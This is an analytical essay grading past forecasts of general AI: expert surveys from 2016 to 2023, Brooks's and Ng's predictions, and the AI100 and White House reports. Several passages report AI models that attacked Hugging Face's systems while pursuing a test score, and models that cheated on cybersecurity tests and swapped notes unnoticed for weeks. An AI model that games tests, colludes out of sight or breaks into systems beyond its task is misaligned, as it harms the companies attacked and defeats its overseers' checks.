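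Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about what the poll meant. Experts can expect superintelligence to be far off and still consider it a serious threat. The 2016 survey, which Dafoe helped to run, gave better evidence of whether they did. Its respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a capable system with slightly wrong goals would protect itself and gather resources to achieve them. Seventy per cent said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Most agreed with Russell that there was a problem but were closer to Etzioni on how urgent it was.

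AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also contains some of the decade's reassurances. It sorts the answers of 74 respondents who described what they thought people most often misunderstood about AI risk. Thirteen said that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, while only two said that people overestimated it. Eleven said that people were wrong to believe AI would control them or come into conflict with them, and five said the same of the idea that AI would go outside its programming.

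### How the wording changes the date

A researcher who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years. The 2016 survey randomly assigned half of the respondents to each question, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions.

Respondents' answers depended on how the question was asked. Those asked when there would be a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability within 40 years put it at only 30%. The same thing happened with smaller tasks. The median respondent thought AI would have an even chance of composing a top-40 pop song within 10 years, but those asked for the chance within 10 years said 27.5%.

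This framing effect recurred in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but some individual tasks showed the opposite effect. Nobody has established the cause. It may be that people who have to name three years must assume the event will happen eventually, while people who can give any percentage can express doubt that it ever will. That might explain the answers about HLMI, but it is a less convincing explanation of the answers about pop songs.

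The gap was larger among respondents who considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before considering all human occupations. Their median chance of full automation within 20 years was 0.01%, whereas the median chance of HLMI by the same date was 10%. AI Impacts notes that these estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, although the two events are nearly the same.

The well-known date of 2061 is an average across the two main ways of asking the question, because the survey's organisers had no good evidence about which was more accurate. It also depends on how the answers were combined. Each respondent supplied three points, and the organisers fitted a curve to each set and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement. The choice of method can make a large difference.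 The original analysis of the 2016 answers gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by about early 2025. When *Forecasting AI Progress* combined the same answers by a different method, the date was late 2033.

Any single date from these surveys is therefore best treated as the middle of a wide range, even before considering whether the experts were right. In 2016, an official could truthfully have told a minister either that the typical researcher expected HLMI in 40 years or that the typical researcher thought it unlikely by then.

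### Scoring the smaller predictions

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Many of these forecasts were short-range, so they offer an early test of the people who also made the long-range ones. Respondents estimated when each of four tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

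In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median forecasts as of February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a lab to do the work, so he looked at what respondents had expected within five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to become feasible, and he judged that ten had.

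Their Brier score was 0.19, but he revised it to 0.21 two days after publication, when he changed two verdicts. Under his scoring rule, the whole change came from one task, explaining a computer's moves in a game to a novice, so a single debatable verdict can shift the score by about 10%.

Levermore's revised post compares the actual forecasts with hypothetical ones. Respondents would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Randomly shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31. He took this as modest evidence that the experts had judged both the overall pace and the order of progress fairly well. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

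A score of 0.21 is still not impressive, because giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the respondents deserve credit for getting the general pace about right. They had only some success in predicting which tasks would come first. Of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, four had become feasible, compared with six of the other 24.

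Levermore acknowledged several weaknesses in the exercise. He had written it quickly, as a blog post. He counted only public achievements, although a lab might have done more in private, and he thought the true number of feasible tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also rounded most forecasts down, so a task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten counted as 10%, which unfairly penalised the experts. He knew of no evidence that people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over forty.

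Two of Levermore's verdicts are also open to challenge. He marked the Atari task as not yet done, but *Forecasting AI Progress* counts it as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. He also marked the high-school history essay as not yet done, because he could find no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT earning high marks. He later commented that he thought OpenAI's GPT-4 met the standard and had probably been ready by his cut-off date. If both tasks count as feasible, the experts' score rises to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On both tasks, the experts would have erred by expecting progress too late.

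### The ten-year answers

Half the respondents estimated the probability that each task would be feasible within 10 years, a period that ended in May or June 2026. The table compares their estimates with what happened for six tasks whose outcome is fairly clear. It also shows when the other half expected each task to have a 50% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so an achievement later in 2026 is evidence that the task was feasible by the summer.

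| Task | Median chance by mid-2026 | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | 2019 | Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players (published July 2019) |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 2026 | Agent57 (published March 2020; Levermore disagreed) |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 65% | 2026 | Feasible by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
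| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | 2026 | Feasible by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 25% | 2023 | Feasible in 2023, in Levermore's later judgement |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | 2051 | Feasible by 2026, judging by much harder proofs that autumn |

AI has done all six tasks, but they are not a fair sample, because successes are much more likely than failures to have a dated announcement. They therefore can't show whether the respondents were well calibrated, though they can show where the large errors were.

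The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 5% chance of matching, within ten years, the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose questions have known answers. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The 2016 respondents also gave a 5% chance to AI routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals, and the half who named years put a 50% chance at 2066. That task included thinking of the theorems as well as proving them. OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 answered questions that people had already posed, so it meets the part that sounds harder, the proving, but doesn't settle whether AI can think of the theorems. The 2019 respondents did somewhat better, since their date for a 50% chance on the Putnam was 29 years earlier than the 2016 group's.

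With some games, the respondents erred in the other direction and expected progress too soon. Their most confident ten-year forecast, at 90%, was that AI would beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds. It had not done so by June 2022, two years after the date by which they gave it an even chance. Possibly no large lab had tried, since university teams won the annual contest in most years. The forecast for the strategy game StarCraft was 70%. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the best.

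The median respondent gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and it did not arrive. Taken alone, that forecast has an almost perfect Brier score. But the same respondents were decades off on mathematics. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task, so a forecaster can badly misjudge the tasks machines learn sooner and still be right about HLMI.

### Thirteen years in one year

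AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers replied in the summer of 2022, a response rate of 17%. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was first published as 2059 and later as 2060, within a year or two of the 2016 survey's date. The October 2023 survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, and put the date at 2047. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

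Between the two surveys, the predicted time until an even chance of HLMI dropped from about 37 years to 24. The passage of time would account for one year of that drop. The later survey covered six publication venues, up from two, but that can't explain the change, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues.

Changing a forecast is no fault in itself, and there was plenty of news in 2023. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies about a one in three chance by 2047 if the probability rises in a straight line. The 2023 respondents gave it a one in two chance by 2047. That revision is substantial but not wild. The 50% date moved so far because the 2022 forecast rose by little more than a percentage point a year, and at that rate a modest change of opinion shifts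 the date by more than a decade.

Reading the 2022 survey as "2060, give or take a few years" therefore overstated what the respondents knew. The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the year's news did. In 2023, respondents who named years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap was wider than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

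The revision also came late. The collective forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while language models went from a minor research topic to systems that could write working code. It changed after a product made such a model available to the public. Some researchers may even have been moving toward later dates. The 2019 survey, the only attempt to follow the same people over time, recontacted the 2016 respondents. Across 49 usable pairs of answers, the 50% date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

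Forecasts for narrow tasks are hard to interpret. Of 18 tasks that *Thousands of AI Authors* traces back to 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. This may be partly because the questions still included tasks that AI had arguably already done. Respondents had to say how many years remained until AI could do each task, so they could not put winning at poker, for example, four years in the past.

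Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that another survey took place in 2024, with results "coming soon". More recent forecasts come from smaller or self-selected groups. For example, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who answered the AI Futures Project's open survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task.

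### A question about control

None of the four surveys of 2010–2020 included a direct question about whether people would keep control of AI. The closest questions were about outcomes. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and in 2019 the figure was 2%. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents were certain of a good outcome, which its organisers thought might be overconfident.

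The question finally appeared in the 2022 survey, where some respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. That outcome is close to lasting loss of control. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

The number is imprecise. Other respondents estimated the probability of the same disaster from AI advances of any kind, and their median was lower, at 5%, although the broader risk can't be smaller than the risk from one cause. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, or that people may find an outcome more probable when a question describes a specific way it could happen. The question also has no deadline, so nothing that happened by 2026 could confirm or refute the answers.

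Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace responds that the invitations did not mention risk and that 95% of people who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. A committed minority therefore probably did not produce the result, but many of the people behind the figure had barely considered the subject. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

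## How far off did well-known researchers say general AI was?

The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 collectively gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. Two of the best-known people offering reassurance spoke of much longer periods. Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel of 2008–09 who had become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, spoke of a few hundred.

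### Centuries, or at least decades

Brooks responded to the warnings of 2014 in a November essay on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought such an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools better than people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them, which would most likely take centuries to develop. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

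Brooks relied partly on Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 old predictions. He took it to mean that nobody knew when human-level AI would come, and that most of the predictions had been "outright wrong". The second claim was too strong, since only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed by the time of the study. And if nobody knew, Brooks had no better grounds for predicting "centuries" than others had for predicting 20 years.

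Brooks also pointed to how little progress researchers had made in understanding brains. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain, with all its behaviours, before he would believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within 50 years. In a later essay, Brooks (2017) noted that scientists had known the wiring of one worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, and that a project to simulate the worm was less than half finished. He had also cited Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who had told *IEEE Spectrum* that a full understanding of the brain's deep principles was decades or centuries away. All of this may have been right about brains, but the language models of the 2020s came from training large networks on text, which did not require simulating a brain.

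Brooks gave a more relevant measure in the 2017 essay, where he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He used this to show how far AI was from improving its own code. He was right that the gap was large, but it seems to have closed quickly. Nine years later, Latent Space judged GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer.

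The table grades the individual claims, with two grades where the answer depends on the definition of general AI.

| Who and when | Where | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2014 | *IEEE Spectrum* interview, as Brooks reported it | A full understanding of the brain is decades or centuries away | Right so far, but not a date for general AI |
| Brooks, November 2014 | Essay | No malevolent AI in the next few hundred years | Right so far |
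| Ng, February 2015 | Press interview | AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years | Too vague to score |
| Ng, March 2016 | Structure Data conference, San Francisco | Worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Too vague to score |
| Brooks, September 2017 | His blog | General AI is "far, far further away" than many pundits say | Too vague to score |
| Brooks, January 2018 | His blog | AI will consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come" | Loose definition: wrong. Strict: right so far |

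Brooks was making predictions as far ahead as 2050, so "a long, long time" in the last row must mean more than nine years. He used "point solution" to mean a system for one job. By 2026, a single model could attempt most kinds of cognitive task.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng explained his comparison most fully in Splinter's 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, colonists there might be dying of pollution and the problem would be urgent, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

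Ng was making a claim about the value of early work, not denying the danger, since overpopulation on Mars would be a real disaster in his example. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that at the 2016 conference he accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to committees that wanted to study the question, but he did not want to sit on one.

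Ng was less cautious in his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he came close to denying the danger. He wrote that he saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" and that such fears were already causing policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". In the same answer he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". He had told his interviewer in 2015 that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. If human-level AI depended on breakthroughs that nobody could predict, he had little basis for putting the danger hundreds of years away.

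But the need for new ideas supports his practical point. In 2015 nobody knew how a human-level machine would work, so anyone designing protections for one might have been solving the wrong problem.

Some early safety work turned out to be productive, a clear counterexample to the idea that nobody could do useful work so far ahead. In 2017, about two years after Ng's interview, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Several of them worked on safety and worried about future AI. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, and companies used it to make language models follow instructions. Ng could fairly reply that the researchers had tried it on the video games and simulated robots of the day, and that it did not require a theory of superintelligence. It also fell well short of solving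 the problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The comparison with Mars is also misleading about how much warning people would get, and waiting is sensible only if the warning comes early enough to leave time for the work. A Mars colony would take decades to fill up, and the colonists could track its population. AI researchers had no comparable measure of how close they were to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their collective forecast for it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

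By 2025 even Brooks expected control to be a major business. He predicted that over the following decade developers would surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and said they had yet to invent it for most applications. He repeats this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He was mainly concerned that models make things up, and wasn't predicting a revolt. But if so much of the work remained, starting earlier might have helped.

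### Brooks puts dates on his predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks (2018) published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He used three labels:

- "No earlier than" (NET) a year means that the event will not happen before that year.
- "By" (BY) a year means that it will have happened by then.
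- "Not in my lifetime" (NIML) means not before 1 January 2050.

Some entries combine the first two to give a window.

He judged how soon a technology would arrive by how far it had already got. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, it was a long way off, and a prototype was still a long way from a product. Only gradual improvements to something already in wide use might arrive soon. He also allowed for slow adoption, citing IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old system was running out of addresses. By his rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the type of traffic.

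Brooks gave no date for general AI, but he wrote that the field was "less than 1% of the way there". He admitted that he had made the figure up and that it might be at least ten times too high. His closest prediction with a timeframe was for a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans. He marked it NIML, meaning "not in my lifetime".

Of the 20 dates in the AI part of the list, 13 are NET, one is NIML, five are BY, and one, for a conversational agent, has no label. With the 14 NET and NIML dates, he predicts only that something will not happen too soon. Four of the BY dates are about what academics, journalists or the field in general would be saying. Only the fifth, dexterous robot hands by 2040, commits him to a new machine ability.

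| 2018 prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Grade here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press starts to say the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct | Doubtful |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct | Right, if it means a new centre of excitement |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Debatable |
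| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | No lab demonstration yet | Right so far, if four-legged robots don't count |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Right so far |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Right so far |
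| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | Too vague to score |

In August 2026, Brooks settled the two 2028 entries early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He had seen no plausible demonstration of either ability, so he ruled out deployment within the remaining 18 months. He left seven AI predictions open in the same post. The one about a mouse is hard for anyone else to judge, because Brooks never set a test for it. In 2018 he wrote only that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it.

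### The language models he didn't see coming

Brooks's entry on deep learning predicted that the press would report that its era was over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he counted the prediction as met, mainly because of an article in *The Economist* with a headline about an understanding of AI's limitations "starting to sink in". But a technology can have limits without its era being over, and deep learning was about to have its greatest success with language models, which are built on deep networks, as Brooks explains in his January 2026 scorecard.

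Brooks's case for counting language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning" goes back to 2018. A reader called Yann, apparently the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, commented under the original post that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, but expected the hype to burst and a new "poster child" to take over within a few years, which would show up in applications to graduate schools. By that standard, ChatGPT and its rivals qualify. Brooks was also right that the key idea was already in print, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in June 2017. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted that the prediction had come true in 2023, and Brooks has said he was lucky with the date.

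Brooks was right about the timing of the next big thing in AI but did not recognise the technology when he saw it. In January 2021 he wrote that he saw no real candidates. In the same post he called GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, a "mirage" whose random rants would keep it out of "any serious product". One reader asked him to address its ability to do arithmetic without specific training, and the way such models improved as they grew. These were better clues to what followed than anything in the post. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Brooks still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

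ChatGPT did not make him expect faster progress overall. In January 2023, Slashdot reported, he wrote that his three fields would move "even slower than I thought five years ago". A year later, in a passage IFLScience quoted, he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". That had not happened by December 2026.

Brooks judged that he had been too optimistic about the conversational agent. In January 2024 he granted that ChatGPT could talk without falling into recognisable patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond the current conversation. By January 2026 he was asking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". In 2018 he had asked only for long-term context and varied conversation. A chatbot that saves notes about its user and rereads them later could arguably meet that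 wording, so a more lenient scorer might have called the prediction a success.

### Why cars and robots suited him better

Brooks was far more accurate about self-driving cars. He kept a chart of what company executives had predicted for them in 2017. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of the 20 predictions had passed and, by his account, none had come true. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat any that were on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

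Brooks was cautious about household robots because he knew about stairs and clutter from iRobot, which had put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. In the January 2026 scorecard he wrote that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum could navigate a house impressively but couldn't handle a single step. Developers had shown humanoid robots dancing and doing somersaults, though on hard floors and after practising those exact moves. He now thinks even his own dates for home robots were too early.

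Brooks's method suited robots and self-driving taxis because a failure can injure someone, a manufacturer has to build and repair every copy, and a taxi company has to win over each city separately. Language models can reach people through phones and computers they already own. Brooks anticipated this in 2018, when he noted beside his entry on conversational agents that devices such as Google Home would allow a "fast track" from laboratory to wide use. But he underestimated how capable the software would become.

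Software matters more than robotics to the question of control. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face needed a network connection but no physical dexterity. So a correct prediction of how long it takes to fill 50 cities with robotaxis is weak evidence about how soon an AI system could become dangerous.

### When the achievement arrives in another form

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. By the end of 2024 the Google-owned company Waymo was running a very similar service in San Francisco. Brooks (2025) conceded that it "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years early, but he did not mark the prediction wrong. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he had said would take longer but differ underneath from what everyone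 had been promised. Waymo's cars had no driver but could ask remote staff for advice, which they did every mile or two, according to reports he cited.

There is a good case that this was fair. Brooks had raised the objection before he lost. In January 2019 he wrote beside a related entry that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". By January 2021 he was telling reporters to ask whether a remote worker could even set a waypoint for a stuck car. Remote help also matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections.

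On the other hand, Brooks commented beside the original entry that this "is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". That describes the service a passenger gets, and Waymo's passengers were getting most of it. By 2024, a taxi driver who had trusted the 2032 date would have been competing with driverless cars.

Brooks has also been inconsistent. In August 2026 he reconsidered his prediction that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This time he counted services with remote helpers, a generous change that made his prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expected to be right, because Waymo had served five cities in 2025 and would have to go from ten in 2026 to 50 in 2027. But if Waymo's service counts for the 50-city prediction, it should also count against the 2032 date. The fairest treatment is to give the 2032 prediction two grades,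 wrong about the service and right so far about cars that need no human help.

Brooks says he has never changed the original text of his tables, but in 2018 he dated the first driverless taxi service in a major city "NET 2022", and his 2025 and 2026 scorecards give the date as "NET 2021". This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't change any verdict, because he doesn't accept any service from before either date.

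A category like this would do more damage if people applied it to general AI. Brooks wrote in 2025 that language models were often "essentially looking up the question in the weights" (the numbers a network learns in training). Someone who reasons that way could dismiss any future system as an imitation and never have to admit that general AI had arrived.

One remedy is to allow an exception only if the forecaster wrote it down before the event. The objection to remote helpers was written down beforehand. The home-robot entry is less secure, because Brooks excluded small four-legged robots in the January 2026 scorecard, where he also judged that nobody had given a demonstration. His reasons included the danger to children and how little else such robots can do in a house. But the 2018 entry required only a robot that could get around, and he accepts that a four-legged robot might be able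 to climb stairs.

### Why "no earlier than" is easier to satisfy

A forecaster who says "no earlier than 2030" is right if the event happens in 2030, in 2090 or never. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He calls the prediction solid but also "probably wildly optimistic". He also now thinks his dates for people on Mars were far too early, but he expects to be able to mark them "not wrong".

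Suppose an invention that has not yet arrived has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. At the start of 2018, a prediction of "no earlier than 2023" would have had a 0.97⁵, or about 86%, chance of being right, while "between 2023 and 2027" would have had a chance of only 0.97⁵ − 0.97¹⁰, or about 12%. Brooks took a risk by giving a window of the second kind for the next big thing, although the vagueness of "big thing" made his prediction safer than the arithmetic suggests.

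An easy prediction can still deserve credit if other people are confidently predicting the opposite. In 2017 car companies were promising full autonomy within a few years, and it took some independence to disagree. A prediction that something is far off deserves less credit if nobody prominent was saying it would come soon. Brooks predicted that a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, but few people in 2018 were promising one.

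The label "no earlier than" also leaves out the probability of an early arrival, which is what someone preparing for dangerous AI most needs to know. A government that puts off its safety planning until the stated date could lose a great deal if the AI arrives ten years early, while a person waiting to buy a household robot loses little from the same error. Brooks attached no probabilities to his dates, so a reader can't tell even from his unusually careful record whether the chance of an early arrival is 1% or 30%.

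## What did official and scientific reports tell governments?

Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni were also among the 17 people who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of AI100, the century-long study that Eric Horvitz had started at Stanford. It came out in September 2016, and the White House published its own report the following month. Both were meant to help governments plan, and both advised them not to let fears about losing control of AI drive their decisions.

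### Stanford's panel on the years to 2030

The panel's job was to describe how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and schools. Human control of AI was a side issue that the panel covered in a handful of sentences. The table splits those sentences, and two related forecasts, into separate claims.

| Claim in 2016 | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI is not "an imminent threat to humankind" | Right |
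| No machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" exists | Right in 2016 |
| Nobody is likely to develop one in the near future | Right to 2021; after that it depends on what counts as such a goal |
| No "race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon | Right so far |
| Such robots are probably not even possible | Too vague to score |
| Near-term AI is unlikely to choose to harm people | Right so far, read narrowly |
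| AI techniques will advance gradually, which will make it easier to adapt | Fair about the techniques, doubtful about adapting |
| Self-driving transport will "soon be commonplace" | Wrong, unless "soon" means more than ten years |

Stuart Russell agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat, but objected that it had dismissed people with long-term concerns and so implied that there was no long-term risk. He made these points in an email to *MIT Technology Review*, whose article survives on gotcha! as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, called the claim about superhuman robots controversial and thought the panel might have been too hasty about unforeseen shifts in technology. Neither predicted a disaster by 2026, so the absence of one doesn't count against them.

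The third claim is the hardest to grade. The panel didn't define "near future", but it went on to describe the useful applications likely to emerge by 2030 instead, so an official could fairly have taken the near future to run until then. The shortest reasonable reading is five years, because another panel was due to revisit the question in 2021. No machine in 2021 came close to fitting the description.

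The AI agents of 2026 are a more serious test of the panel's claim. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and the models that cheated on cybersecurity tests swapped notes for weeks before anyone noticed. If a goal counts as long-term when a system pursues it for days without new instructions, the claim has failed. But "self-sustaining" suggests a goal that a machine would keep up by itself, and on that reading the claim is right so far. OpenAI's staff had chosen the mathematical problem, and the cheating models were trying to score well on tests that people had set. Nobody has shown that either group would have kept going once the work was over.

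The stricter reading is closer to the panel's words, but it is a poor guide to danger because officials who relied on it would have watched for machines with lasting goals of their own. The models that attacked Hugging Face did not need such goals to be dangerous. They went too far in completing a task they had been assigned.

The claim about choosing to harm people has the same weakness. The attack was a by-product of trying to do well on a test, so it doesn't clearly contradict the panel, but it still harmed a company. The AI100 panel did better in its discussion of the law, where it warned that AI might behave in ways its designers did not expect. It added that courts would have to work out whom to hold accountable when an AI system did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Breaking into another company's computers is an example of such an act.

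The panel expected no sudden jumps in technique, although it said small improvements could occasionally produce "game-changing applications". ChatGPT fits that exception well. Its network design was five years old, but researchers revised their forecasts sharply after its release. Gradual progress in the laboratory did little to help people outside it, and many inside it, adapt.

The panel also overestimated some advances and underestimated others. It thought that by 2030 a typical city would probably have flying vehicles and personal robots as well as self-driving cars and trucks, but in 2026 Waymo was serving only about ten US cities. It expected people to concentrate on what machines could not do as well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression", but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks may not have agreed with all of these forecasts, since his own predictions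 about driverless taxis were cautious.

### Decades away, with a footnote

The White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council's staff wrote it after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. The report contains two forecasts about general AI.

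The first forecast is in the covering letter, where John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within 20 years. The second is in the main text, which reports a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The council's technology committee agreed with them. If "decades" means at least two, both forecasts run until about October 2036.

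The main text uses the usual definition of general AI, which no system had strictly met by December 2026, so the second forecast is right so far, with half of its minimum period gone. The letter's wording is looser, and the best models of 2026 arguably do have broadly applicable intelligence comparable to a person's. If they do, something "very unlikely" happened within half the forecast period, and if Holdren and Smith meant a 5% chance, their Brier score would be 0.90.

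The council's own evidence contradicted its claim that experts had reached a consensus. A footnote to that claim gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. Later the council cited the 50% date from Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2040, but left out the 10% date, 2022. "At least decades" was a reasonable summary of what a typical expert expected, but the council presented it as the earliest that experts considered possible.

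Another footnote cites a large review of technology forecasts, which found that those for more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". The council therefore had good reason to distrust the long-range forecasts it was relying on.

The report's technical reasoning has held up less well than its conclusion. The council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, had made little headway over decades. It added in a footnote that generalising a single narrow solution had proved "infeasible". That was a fair description of the past, but language models began as narrow tools for predicting text, and developers made them into systems that could attempt most kinds of cognitive task by training much larger models on much more text.

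The council did ask researchers how a government might notice general AI approaching, and got three kinds of answer.

- **Broader tasks.** A single system copes with a wide range of loosely defined work. The example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning, and nobody had built one by 2026.
- **Unified methods.** One method handles jobs that used to need several. The transformer had done this for much of language and image processing by the early 2020s.
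- **Transfer learning.** A model applies what it learned in one task to others. In the council's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would then pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. Large language models could do all of these by 2023.

Two of the three signs had therefore appeared within about seven years. The council recommended that officials track such milestones and report on them to senior leaders, and that companies tell the government when they were close to one. It did not recommend what the government should do once a milestone was reached. It also foresaw that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories more secretive. This had become a difficulty by 2026, since OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model.

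### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council's most important advice was that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It didn't argue that the concerns were false. Its argument had three steps:

1. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
2. The best preparation for the extreme risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, while paying for research on the longer-term ones.
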